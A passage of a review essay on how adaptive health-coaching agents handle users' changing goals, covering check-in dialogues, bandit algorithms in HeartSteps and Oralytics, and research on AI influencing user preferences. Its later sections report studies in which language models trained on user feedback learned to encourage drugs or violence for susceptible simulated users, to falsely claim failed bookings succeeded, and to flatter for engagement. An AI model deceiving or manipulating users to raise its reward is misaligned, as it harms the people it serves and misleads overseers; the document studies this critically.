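Users can also give clear and honest answers that an agent should not act on. Chen mentions people who want help exercising to a dangerous degree or skipping medication against medical advice. The agent could refuse, gently steer the person towards something else or bring in a human expert, but Chen leaves open when it should do each.

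The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of Chen's studies followed people through months of real use. Participants read scripts, imagined future lapses or discussed a storyboard. Chen names testing in real life as the natural next step. Such tests could first measure whether users find the advice relevant and feel understood, since long-term changes in behaviour are hard to attribute to one cause.

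Some long-term evidence comes from a different kind of conversation, in which users ask a voice assistant to explain its behavior. *Voice assistants accountability through explanatory dialogues* (2024) reports on 19 households that could do this with Amazon's Alexa for 19 months. Alexa often gave a single answer that ignored the situation. Over time, people dealt with errors in other ways, such as turning the device off, instead of starting a conversation about what had gone wrong. This is discouraging for any agent that waits for users to report a mismatch, but less so for alignment dialogues, in which the agent can start the conversation and ask follow-up questions.

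Human coaching offers some indirect support for asking. Fjeldsoe and colleagues tested a text-message programme that included a call from a coach to update people's goals, and the programme led to a lasting gain in activity. But the trial did not test the call separately.

### When an agent should ask

Focus-group participants often wanted to know why the agent could not just learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues respond by pointing to the trade-off between correctness, effort and privacy described earlier. They present it as a conjecture and add that the best balance may differ between people and from moment to moment.

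Supporters of this view respond to complaints about tone by proposing better design. The agent can acknowledge that John is tired before it mentions the missed run, explain why it is asking, and offer an alternative. One participant suggested letting users choose between a tough trainer and a very empathetic one. Chen adds that empathy should depend on the user's state, citing evidence that people who are not stressed may build more rapport with an agent that doesn't express it. Chen also argues that when a dialogue fails to collect useful information, the design is probably at fault, not the user. That is a sensible rule for designers, but it does not help an agent recognise a misleading answer.

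Chen assumes that better-fitting support will help people change their behaviour. As evidence, Chen cites earlier research in which discussing people's beliefs and goals strengthened their intention to change, but acknowledges that people often fail to act on their intentions.

Until someone has tested these dialogues over months, the safest policy is for the agent to ask only when the answer could change the support it gives. If John misses a run in heavy rain, the agent can check the weather and wait. If he misses three in a row in good weather, he might need a later reminder, a different sport or a rest, so a question is worth the interruption. With 13 missed runs by April, this rule would lead to at most four conversations of three questions each, for a maximum of 12 questions instead of 52.

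Chen recommends asking about the obstacle first, then preferences and outcomes, and values last. An agent that learned John's values at setup may not need to ask about them again. People's values change slowly, as the previous section showed, and questions about them were unpopular and unproductive. In April, John is more likely to have something useful to tell the agent about his knee, his working hours or his interest in swimming.

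The agent should also check in occasionally when all seems well. If it asks only after a lapse, it will never question someone who follows its advice for reasons of their own, as John does when he cycles to work for the environment. Chen and colleagues do not say how often to check in. Given how often the young adults with diabetes revised their goals at monthly coaching sessions, a monthly check-in would be a reasonable starting point for practical goals. The agent could briefly ask John whether he still wants to run, with "yes" and "something else" as answers and a box for his own words.

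## The view that the agent should learn from what the user does

People who hold the third view think the agent should keep adjusting its support using the steps John's wristband counts every day. If the agent only asked him about his goals once a month, it would go about thirty days between answers. With the step record, John has nothing to fill in, and the agent can respond to changes he has not noticed, such as a slow drift from walking in the morning to walking at lunchtime.

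Questions can also miss things that behaviour reveals. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people often struggle to put their needs and motives into words, even when asked. Answers given at setup go out of date too. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* argues that rules based only on an initial assessment cannot keep up with behaviour that varies with the situation and over time, although the trial it reports had no significant result on its main two-month measure.

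Chen and colleagues objected that behaviour shows what John does, not what he wants to do. Most learning agents that researchers have tried with patients avoid this problem because people choose the goal, and the software learns only which prompts, and when, lead to more of the behaviour that serves it. If John stays in bed after a seven o'clock reminder, such an agent counts this as a failure of the reminder, not as evidence that he likes staying in bed.

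### Bandits and Thompson sampling

These agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own decisions. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens at each decision point. The algorithm receives the state, which is the information it has about the user and the situation. It then selects an action, such as sending a prompt or staying silent. Afterwards the algorithm, not the user, receives a reward, which is a number that scores what happened next. The designers have programmed the algorithm to increase this number.

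The simplest algorithms of this type are called bandits, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines and does not know which pays best. Playing the machine that looks best so far earns money but gives no information about the others, while trying the others costs money if they are worse. A contextual bandit handles the same problem when the payout depends on the circumstances. A suggestion to walk might work for John at lunchtime and fail after dinner, so the algorithm estimates the reward of each action in each state.

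Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is a way to decide how much to experiment. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the effect of a prompt instead of a single best guess. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the rule as a kind of matching, in which the algorithm chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) explains that when the only options are a prompt and no prompt, the algorithm sends a prompt with the probability that its effect is positive.

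Suppose the agent estimates that a lunchtime prompt benefits John by 0.10 on some scale. It has little data, so the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.20. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, there is a 69% chance that the true benefit is above zero, and the agent sends the prompt 69% of the time. A few weeks later the estimate is still 0.10, but the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.05. The chance of a positive benefit is now 98%, so the agent almost always sends it. If the estimate had settled at −0.10 instead, the agent would send it 2% of the time.

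An ordinary contextual bandit optimizes only the immediate reward, so it can't account for the possibility that today's prompt will make John less likely to read tomorrow's. Because most prompts do some good at the time, it tends to send too many. More elaborate reinforcement learning can model how each action changes the user's later states, but it needs far more data than one person provides in a few months. The designers of the two systems below kept the bandit and added an estimate of each prompt's later negative effects.

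### The HeartSteps V2 algorithm

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for the second version of the walking app HeartSteps. That version's trial lasted 90 days and was for people with stage 1 hypertension (mildly raised blood pressure). The algorithm learns separately for each person and repeats the following steps.

1. Five times a day, at times the user has chosen, the phone assembles the state. This includes whether a suggestion is appropriate, the user's location, the temperature, recent step counts, use of the app, and a measure of recent prompts called dosage.
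2. If a suggestion is appropriate, the algorithm calculates a probability of sending one and draws lots.
3. The action is either a suggestion to walk, worded to fit the situation, or nothing.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. On this scale, a benefit of 0.10 means roughly 10% more steps.
5. Each night, the algorithm updates its estimates from all the user's data so far and uses them the next day.

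The nightly update is a Bayesian regression, which combines an earlier estimate with new data and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. The earlier estimate comes from the 37 participants in the first HeartSteps trial. Suppose the benefit of a lunchtime prompt is estimated at 0.15 from their data and 0.05 from John's, each with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The combined estimate is 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

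The regression model is:

R = g(S)ᵀα₀ + π f(S)ᵀα₁ + (A − π) f(S)ᵀβ + noise

R is the reward and S is the state. A is 1 if the agent sent a suggestion and 0 if it did not, and π is the probability that it would send one. The features in g(S), such as the previous half hour's steps and the temperature, help predict how much the user will walk without a suggestion. The features in f(S), which may alter the effect of a suggestion, are dosage, app use, location and how much the user's activity at that time of day has varied over the past week. The estimated benefit of a suggestion in state S is f(S)ᵀβ, the sum of these features weighted by β. The middle term makes the estimates less noisy.

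The model uses A − π where an ordinary regression would use A. Liao and colleagues call this action-centering, and it protects the estimated benefit from mistakes about what the user would have done anyway. Suppose John walks 500 steps after every lunchtime decision point and 100 after every evening one, whether or not he gets a suggestion. The agent sends suggestions with probability 0.8 at lunchtime and 0.2 in the evening. Moments with a suggestion then average 420 steps, and moments without one average 180. A simple comparison would show a benefit of 240 steps, although the suggestions had no effect.

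With centering, a lunchtime suggestion counts as 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a lunchtime without one counts as 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The first happens 80% of the time and the second 20%, so they cancel: 0.8 × 0.2 × 500 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 500 = 0. The evening figures cancel too, and the estimated effect is correctly zero. Centering still works if John's ordinary walking changes in ways the model does not capture, for example because he has moved house, but it does not protect against a change in how he responds to the suggestions.

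Finally, the algorithm keeps every sending probability between 0.1 and 0.8. This gives researchers moments with and without a suggestion in every kind of situation, which they need to analyse the data afterwards. It also stops the agent from settling permanently on one policy. An agent that never sent evening suggestions could not discover that John had started to welcome them. The drawback is that users get some unwanted messages. Even someone who never responds will get about one suggestion every two days if they are always available, or 45 over the 90 days.

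### Dosage and the cost of a prompt

Dosage is a running total of recent prompts that fades with time. At each decision point, the algorithm multiplies the previous value by 0.95 and adds 1 if the agent has sent anything since the last decision point:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95 Xₜ + (1 if the agent sent a prompt, otherwise 0)

If the agent sends all five prompts on the first day, dosage rises from 0 to about 4.5. After a week at that rate, it is about 16.7. It then approaches 20, the level at which the 5% that fades at each step equals the 1 that each prompt adds. The weight of a single prompt halves in about 13.5 decision points, or just under three days. Dosage also counts the app's separate messages about sitting too long, since these can be a burden too.

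Dosage affects the decision in two ways. It is one of the features in f(S), so the algorithm can learn that a suggestion has less effect on someone who has recently had many. It also determines the estimated future cost of a suggestion, written η. To calculate η, the algorithm uses a deliberately simple model in which a suggestion affects later rewards only by raising dosage. It compares the total later reward it expects if it sends nothing now, H(x, 0), with the total if it sends a suggestion, H(x, 1):

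η(x) = γ [H(x, 0) − H(x, 1)]

Here x is the current dosage and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. In an invented example, a suggestion raises dosage by 1 at the next decision point, and the increase shrinks by 5% at each point after that. If each unit of dosage at a decision point lowers the reward there by 0.008, and γ is 0.9, the total loss of discounted reward is 0.008 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.05. If each unit lowers the reward by 0.024, the loss is about 0.15.

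Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a suggestion with the probability that its benefit is above zero. HeartSteps V2 uses the probability that its benefit is above η. For John, with an estimated benefit of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the results are:

| Estimated future cost | Chance that the benefit exceeds the cost | Sending probability after the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 80% |
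| 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 16% | 16% |

The future cost can therefore sharply reduce prompting even when the immediate benefit stays the same. But the upper limit keeps small costs from changing the number of suggestions. At a cost of 0.05, John gets as many as he would at no cost.

Liao and colleagues tested the design in simulations based on the first HeartSteps trial. It earned more total reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 simulated participants. Ordinary Thompson sampling lacked both the penalty for later negative effects and action-centering, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

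The agent does not look very far ahead, either. In all three rounds of simulation, the best discount was 0.9 per decision point. At that rate, a reward one day later counts for 59% of its value and a reward one week later for about 2.5%. The algorithm can therefore account for annoyance over the next few days, but gives almost no weight to whether John will still find the agent useful in April.

### How quickly the agent follows a change

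In early pilot data from eight people, the algorithm adjusted slowly. One participant, who had been getting many suggestions, began to respond less around 10 July, but the probability of sending one did not really start to fall until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the algorithm should have reacted sooner and that its estimate of the future harm from sending suggestions needed improvement. For another participant, the estimated benefit fell below zero, but the agent kept sending suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too much for an app that people were meant to use for months.

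One reason for the delay is that the nightly update gives equal weight to every past day. Suppose suggestions benefit John by 0.10 for his first 60 days and then stop working. Fifteen days later, the average over all his data is still 0.08, and it takes another 45 days to fall to 0.05. The estimate can fall faster if the change coincides with something in the state, such as a rise in dosage or a drop in app use. If John has only lost interest in walking, the state may not show the change.

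This weakens the claim that learning from behaviour keeps an agent up to date. As such an agent collects more data, its estimates become more stable and it takes longer to notice that an old pattern has ended. It could give more weight to recent data, but half an hour of steps is a noisy measure, so estimates from a few days would fluctuate. Six days is still much quicker than waiting for a monthly question, although the agent would have learned only that the suggestions had stopped working, not why.

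### How Oralytics handles its reward and change over time

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that 79 people enrolled for 70 days each. Twice a day, before each person's usual brushing times, the app's algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the prompts told people they had won a gift for themselves or a favourite charity, or gave them questions and answers or feedback on their brushing.

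An electronic toothbrush supplies the data for the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality as the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. They cap it at 180 so that the algorithm does not learn to encourage excessive brushing. The reward is brushing quality minus a cost, and the cost applies only if the agent has just sent a prompt:

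- 100 points if the person has recently averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and has had prompts at more than about half of recent decision points;
- another 100 points if the person has had prompts at more than about 80% of recent decision points, however well they brush.

Before the trial, the team planned to use the 100-point weights, which are large, subject to more data. If someone who already brushes well has had prompts at 60% of recent decision points and then brushes for 120 seconds, the session scores 120 without a prompt and 20 with one. For someone who brushes badly, the same prompt takes nothing off the score. The team chose this rule because they judged that people who are already doing well will tire of prompts sooner.

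This penalty serves the same purpose as η in HeartSteps V2. In Oralytics, experts set the thresholds in advance, while HeartSteps V2 re-estimates the future penalty every night. The Oralytics method is cruder but needs less data and is less likely to fail mid-trial.

Before the trial, Trella and colleagues tested different penalties for over-prompting on simulated users. The simulated users became less responsive after too many prompts and recovered if the agent eased off for a week. In every version of the simulation, an algorithm with no penalty did worst. But the simulation used the same thresholds as the penalty, so it assumed that people tire of prompts under exactly the conditions the penalty was meant to prevent. The team built the simulation on brushing data from 13 people who had received no prompts, and had to guess how those people would have responded to them. The result therefore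 shows only that the penalty works if people behave as the designers expected.

Oralytics handles change over time mainly through its state, which includes the time of day, the person's average brushing and share of prompts over the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before. If someone's brushing gets worse in week six, these averages shift, and the agent can respond the next day using what it has learned about poor brushers. The algorithm also updates its estimates every Sunday from all participants' data.

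Pooling everyone's data lets the agent learn faster when it has little information about each person, and people who join late benefit from the data of those who joined earlier. But when one person's preferences change, that change has little influence on a shared model. In simulations based on the finished trial, average brushing quality over ten weeks was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person, so the choice hardly mattered for average brushing.

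In their design guidelines, Trella and colleagues had warned that people's responses may depend on how long they have been using an app, and that events such as a new wave of a pandemic may affect everyone at once. The algorithm's state leaves out these changes. It does not include the day of the study, although the simulated users' behaviour could vary with it. If prompts grow stale by week eight, the agent can detect this only indirectly, through the weekly updates or a fall in brushing or app use.

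### Language-model agents that infer motives

HeartSteps V2 and Oralytics learn how to pursue a goal that someone else chose. Some newer agents use language models to infer what the user is trying to achieve. This could help with John's missed runs. If his computer also showed that he had looked up the local pool's opening hours three times, an agent might work out, before he said so, that he wanted to swim.

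Zhao and colleagues describe a method called behaviour latticing, which builds a description of the user in three layers. They argue that agents which record only what people do tend to help them do more of it, even when this is against their interests. For example, a student who has ChatGPT do her homework may get help doing that more efficiently instead of the protected time she needs to learn the subject.

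1. A language model turns screenshots of the user's computer into factual observations, such as which document they edited and what they asked a chatbot.
2. At the end of each day, a reasoning model groups observations that conflict or form a pattern and suggests a motive that would explain each group.
3. The model does the same with the daily conclusions, which separates motives that recur over several days from those that appeared only once.

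The layers form a lattice rather than a tree because one observation can support several conclusions. In one example, a person who juggles administrative tasks may be overcommitted, which fits with volunteering for extra work, or may be putting off something harder, which fits with a list of unfinished priorities. The system keeps the evidence for each conclusion, so a developer or user could in principle trace a conclusion back to the original observations.

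The team first asked nine people to rate statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. The lattice's conclusions scored 1.17 for how much they revealed about who the person was, while statements from an existing method that sticks more closely to observed behaviour scored −0.37. The lattice scored 1.30 for accuracy and the existing method scored 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but it could easily be real because the sample was so small. It is also what one would expect, since a guess about someone's motives can be wrong in more ways than a record of their actions.

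Zhao and colleagues then built an agent called Dawn, which uses the conclusions to suggest ways of helping with a task. Twelve other people compared its suggestions with those of an agent given only information about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Dawn 4.60 and the other agent 3.84 for addressing their underlying needs. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. When someone writing a report often switched to social media, for example, Dawn proposed short work sessions with planned breaks, while the other agent proposed an outline.

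These ratings are promising, but participants only read the proposals on a screen, and the study did not test whether anyone worked better afterwards. Dawn also drew its conclusions from only three days of computer use. One participant's data came from her spring break, and she said the conclusions described who she was at that moment and not how she saw herself. Dawn concluded that another participant's cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for time but not that this was a problem, so Dawn had observed his behaviour correctly but added its own value judgement.

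A longer record would help with the first kind of error, because a week off would no longer dominate the data. It would help less with the second, because months of data can show that a person cooks every Thursday but not whether they should stop. A long record also brings back the problem of old data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent would need to give less weight to patterns from a year ago than to those from last week, and that users should be able to correct its conclusions in conversation.

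Another approach is to learn from conversation and ask only when necessary. *Towards Proactive Personalization of LLMs through Profile Customization for Individual Users* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PersonalAgent, which revises a profile of the user after each message. The profile has more than 180 possible entries, from personality to shopping preferences, and each stays blank until the user reveals something relevant. When a request depends on a blank entry, the agent asks the user about it. On test conversations that left out information the agent needed, PersonalAgent scored 68.4%, compared with 34.7% for the same language model without the method.

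This is a sensible way to ask fewer questions, but the agent can spot a blank entry more easily than an outdated one. If John's profile records that he likes running, the agent has no reason to ask whether he still does. The tests used prepared conversations, not months of use, so they show that the agent can fill gaps in its user model but not that it can tell when a person has changed.

Some of these methods intrude on privacy more than others, since a step count reveals less than a continuous record of someone's screen. Dawn discards screenshots that contain addresses on a list of sensitive sites. Zhao and colleagues stress the need for explicit consent, because the same conclusions could be used for surveillance or persuasion.

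### When the goal goes out of date

The main weakness of learning from behaviour, which simpler JITAIs share, is that the designers fix the goal in advance. HeartSteps V2 sets that goal through its reward, the number of steps the user takes in the next half hour. Suppose John takes up swimming in March and leaves his wristband in the locker. The agent records no steps on swimming evenings and treats any suggestions it sent then as failures. It might learn to send fewer in the evening and more at lunchtime, when he still walks. Its reward might then rise while its support for the exercise John now cares about got worse.

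A better learning algorithm would not solve this problem. It would more quickly learn the best times to get John to walk, but it would still be trying to get him to walk. The algorithm estimates which actions increase the reward but does not test whether the reward is still the right one. An agent that tries to increase the wrong measure may also start to influence what its user wants, which is the concern of the fourth view.

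The developers of HeartSteps have since changed the reward. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* explains that newer research links lasting activity more closely to how people feel about exercise than to short bursts of it. For the third version, the team therefore chose feelings about physical activity as the outcome and redesigned the walking suggestions to go with something pleasant. The designers, not the algorithm, made this substantial correction between versions, and they based it on evidence about people in general rather than on a change in any particular user's goal.

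Clinical trials have a good reason to wait before changing the algorithm, because a change partway through would make it unclear what the trial had tested. Trella and colleagues call design decisions a "one-way door" for this reason. A commercial app has no such constraint and could change a user's reward on any day, if it had a way to detect that the reward needed changing.

The usual safety checks would not help the agent notice that a user had quietly changed their mind about what they wanted. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff monitored Oralytics and MiWaves, a programme for young adults who use cannabis. They looked for problems such as missing data, software crashes and an unreasonable number of prompts. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, they found that one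 participant had received the support option meant for another.

An agent could combine the two sources of information by asking John what he is trying to achieve and learning from his behaviour how best to help. The monthly check-in would then determine the reward. Switching to a new reward creates more work for the agent, however. If John answers "something else" in April and types "swimming", the agent needs a way to measure swimming, which a step count does not provide. It would also have to relearn which prompts work, because three months of data on what makes John walk after lunch would be of little use in predicting what would get him to the pool.

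## The view that adaptation can turn the agent away from the user's goals

The fourth view is that an agent that keeps adapting will sometimes make its user easier to please, and that its data will then show a contented user. The learning agents in the previous section treat John's goal as fixed and try out prompts to see what he does, but a prompt can also change what he wants. If an agent's reward depends on John's reactions, the reward can rise because the support has improved or because John has become easier to please.

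*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have reconsidered how she wants to live, or the assistant, trained to maximize her satisfaction, may have been soothing her worries about her health because that pleased her more than encouragement to eat well. Alice is satisfied in both cases, so one can't tell from her satisfaction which happened.

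### The Dynamic Reward MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of the problems that reinforcement learning solves. It has the states, actions and rewards described earlier, and each action affects which state comes next. The function that assigns the rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

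- **S**, the states of the outside world, such as the weather or whether John has run this week.
- **Θ**, the cognitive states John could be in. Each one, written θ, covers everything that affects how he rates the agent's actions, including his preferences, beliefs and mood.
- **A**, the actions open to the agent, including doing nothing.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and John from θ to θ′.
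- **R_θ(s, a, s′)**, the rating that John would give to action a and its result while in cognitive state θ.

Because the agent's actions can change θ, they can change the ratings it receives later. John can also rate the same week of running differently in January and in April. The agent needs a single total to maximize, so its designers must decide which θ to use when rating each step. The choice doesn't matter if one plan is best under every θ that John could reach. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that the best plan depends on which θ the designers use.

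On this account, an agent influences its user if the user's θ develops differently than it would have if the agent had always done nothing. The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate persuasion. Most successful exercise coaches would count as influencing their users, since someone who takes up running may well come to feel differently about it. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish bad influence from good.

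### An example over ten weeks

In an invented example, when John sets up the agent, he values a week of running at 6 and an easy week at 2. The agent can support his running for all ten weeks, or it can spend week 1 persuading him that rest is better. The week of persuasion is worth 0 to him, but afterwards he values a week of running at 3 and an easy week at 9.

Suppose instead that John hurts his knee just before week 1. The injury changes his values to the same 3 and 9, without any influence from the agent.

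| Situation and plan | Total by current values | Total by setup values |
|---|---|---|
| No injury: ten weeks of running | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| No injury: persuasion, then nine easy weeks | 0 + 9 × 9 = 81 | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Injury: ten weeks of running | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Injury: ten easy weeks | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

An agent that maximizes John's current ratings will persuade him to rest, because that scores 81 rather than 60. An agent that uses his setup values will support his running without trying to change his mind, because that scores 60 rather than 18. After the injury, the setup values still favour running by 60 to 20, although John now prefers easy weeks by 90 to 30. Using current ratings therefore fails when the agent can persuade John, and using setup values fails after the injury. His new values are the same in both situations, so the agent would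 also need to know whether persuasion or injury caused the change.

Whether persuasion earns more than running depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Over H weeks, persuasion earns 9(H − 1) by current values and running earns 6H, so the two are equal at three weeks and persuasion earns more from four weeks onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for problems where values can change only once and irreversibly. If the change leads to a higher average reward in the long run, an agent that maximizes current ratings and plans far enough ahead will cause it.

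Planning only a short way ahead causes a different problem, which they illustrate with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so an agent that ignores the future will keep using it. Similarly, a support agent might keep sending John alarming messages that get him out of the door today but lead him to ignore the next ten. The short horizon of HeartSteps V2 at least means it has little to gain from slow persuasion.

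Comparing 81 with 60 also assumes that a 9 from the persuaded John is worth one and a half times a 6 from John at setup. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves make sense. If persuasion has only made John score more generously, the agent gains 21 points without making him better off.

### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which is a different answer to the question of whose ratings should count.

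| Objective | Ratings that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's ratings at each moment (θₜ) | Rewards turning the user into someone who gives higher ratings |
| Final reward | The user's ratings at the end (θ_H), applied to every step | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The user's ratings at the start (θ₀), applied to every step | Can hold the user to old values or leave them unhappy later |
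| Natural shifts reward | The ratings the user would have given at each moment without the agent | Cannot aim for better values than the user would have reached alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's ratings at each moment, but only for plans that leave θ to develop as it would have without the agent | May rule out almost everything except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's ratings of the present step only | Misses delayed harm, and limits what the agent can achieve |
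| Privileged reward | One set of ratings that the designers consider correct (θ*) | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of ratings the user could come to have; each must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | One disagreement can leave doing nothing as the only option |

Final reward gives the agent even more incentive to influence the user than real-time reward does. If the agent gives John nine easy weeks and persuades him only in week 10, the plan scores 81 by his final values, although he valued each of those weeks at just 2 at the time. With real-time reward, waiting until week 10 to persuade him would lower the score from 60 to 54, for nine weeks of running and one of persuasion. Carroll and colleagues see the usual training of chatbots on human ratings as close to final reward, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade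 them. They compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximize clicks.

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both give sensible results for John. Without the agent, he would have kept the values he had at setup if healthy and changed them if injured, so both objectives favour running if he is healthy and rest if he is injured. Myopic reward gives the same results because persuading him takes a whole week, but it fails on clickbait.

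Nobody can observe what John would have wanted without the agent, and a randomized trial could estimate it only as a group average. These two objectives also serve John badly if he hopes to learn to enjoy running. With natural shifts reward, the agent would judge its work by the values of a John who never learned to enjoy it. The constrained version would rule out any plan that taught him to enjoy running.

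ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning no possible version of the user would rather the agent had done nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, the agent chooses one that cannot be improved for one version of the user without making it worse for another.

Suppose John would have ten easy weeks if the agent did nothing. Those weeks would be worth 20 by his setup values and 90 by the values he would have after persuasion. Each week of running adds 4 to the first total but takes 6 from the second, so even one week fails the test. Persuasion also fails, because it scores 18 by his setup values, less than the 20 for doing nothing. Although John is healthy and asked for help with running, the agent must therefore do nothing because of values he would hold only if the agent persuaded him.

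### Reward lock-in

Initial reward can lead to reward lock-in, in which an agent keeps a person tied to the values they had when the agent learned them. This risk is easy to overlook because the agent gains nothing from higher ratings later. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Overcooked, a cooking game in which a person and a robot share a kitchen. The player initially likes only delivering finished dishes but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximizes the player's initial ratings can gain by blocking the player's way to the onions, even when picking one up would raise the team's score.

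Lock-in would occur if the agent's running reminders helped keep John from taking up swimming. If he had already taken up swimming and the reminders continued, the agent would only be out of date.

Asking again may not solve the problem, because a user who has been locked in may say that they want to stay as they are. This weakens the case for the monthly check-in suggested earlier. If the agent has praised running for three months and never mentioned any other sport, John's "yes" in April is poor evidence that he would have chosen running for himself.

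An assistant that follows a person's initial values can also drive them away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition would turn him into a poet who dislikes being one, and would then keep encouraging him.

### Why the ratings cannot settle the matter

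In one of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energizes her, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, constant nudging scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the ratings she holds at each step, while leaving her alone scores 30.

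Carroll and colleagues use the same ratings for Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first but wants more conspiracy content once he believes it. Many people would accept the trainer that nudges Diana and condemn the system that converted Bob, but no formula that uses only the ratings can treat the two differently. The paper also leaves open whether nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons to want to be left alone.

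This is a serious problem for support agents, which often have to push people past their reluctance. Designers cannot avoid it by measuring preferences more accurately, because the example assumes they already know every rating.

### Training language models on user feedback

The theory shows which behavior would be rewarded, but not whether real training produces it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected the conversations with especially positive or negative feedback and trained the model on them.

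The model had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the test conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated therapy users to take drugs or commit violence if they said they wanted to, because those users rewarded encouragement. In another task, where a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

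In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores barely changed on standard tests, including tests of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own goals. In a drinking app, a vulnerable 2% could be the people who most need its help, and average ratings would not show what was happening to them.

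Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the results show what training can do with such feedback but don't measure how common that feedback is. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. The team tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm. The experiments therefore show models exploiting users' existing weaknesses, but don't show them changing anyone's values over weeks.

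In later work at Meta with real users, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a message (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team built a model to predict which replies would get one, and combined its predictions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Giving the predictions a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

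The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Too much emphasis on hearts led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to end a conversation. The prediction model also sometimes gave correct refusals low scores.

These effects are much milder than those in the simulations, although an average over a million or more prompts could hide harm to a small group. The choice of signal also matters. Hearts seem to show what users like, but the team chose them partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

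In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explicitly aimed to increase engagement. They developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

Because data on users' own behaviour were too noisy, this project based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. It used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes only to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues say that using such signals well in reinforcement learning remains an open problem.

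A measure that suits an entertainment product can be wrong for a support agent. If John's coach gives him good advice and he closes the app to go for a run, the ten-minute measure counts the reply as a failure. The tests also lasted seven days each, so higher engagement in them doesn't show whether people were better off months later.

### How personalization can serve the provider

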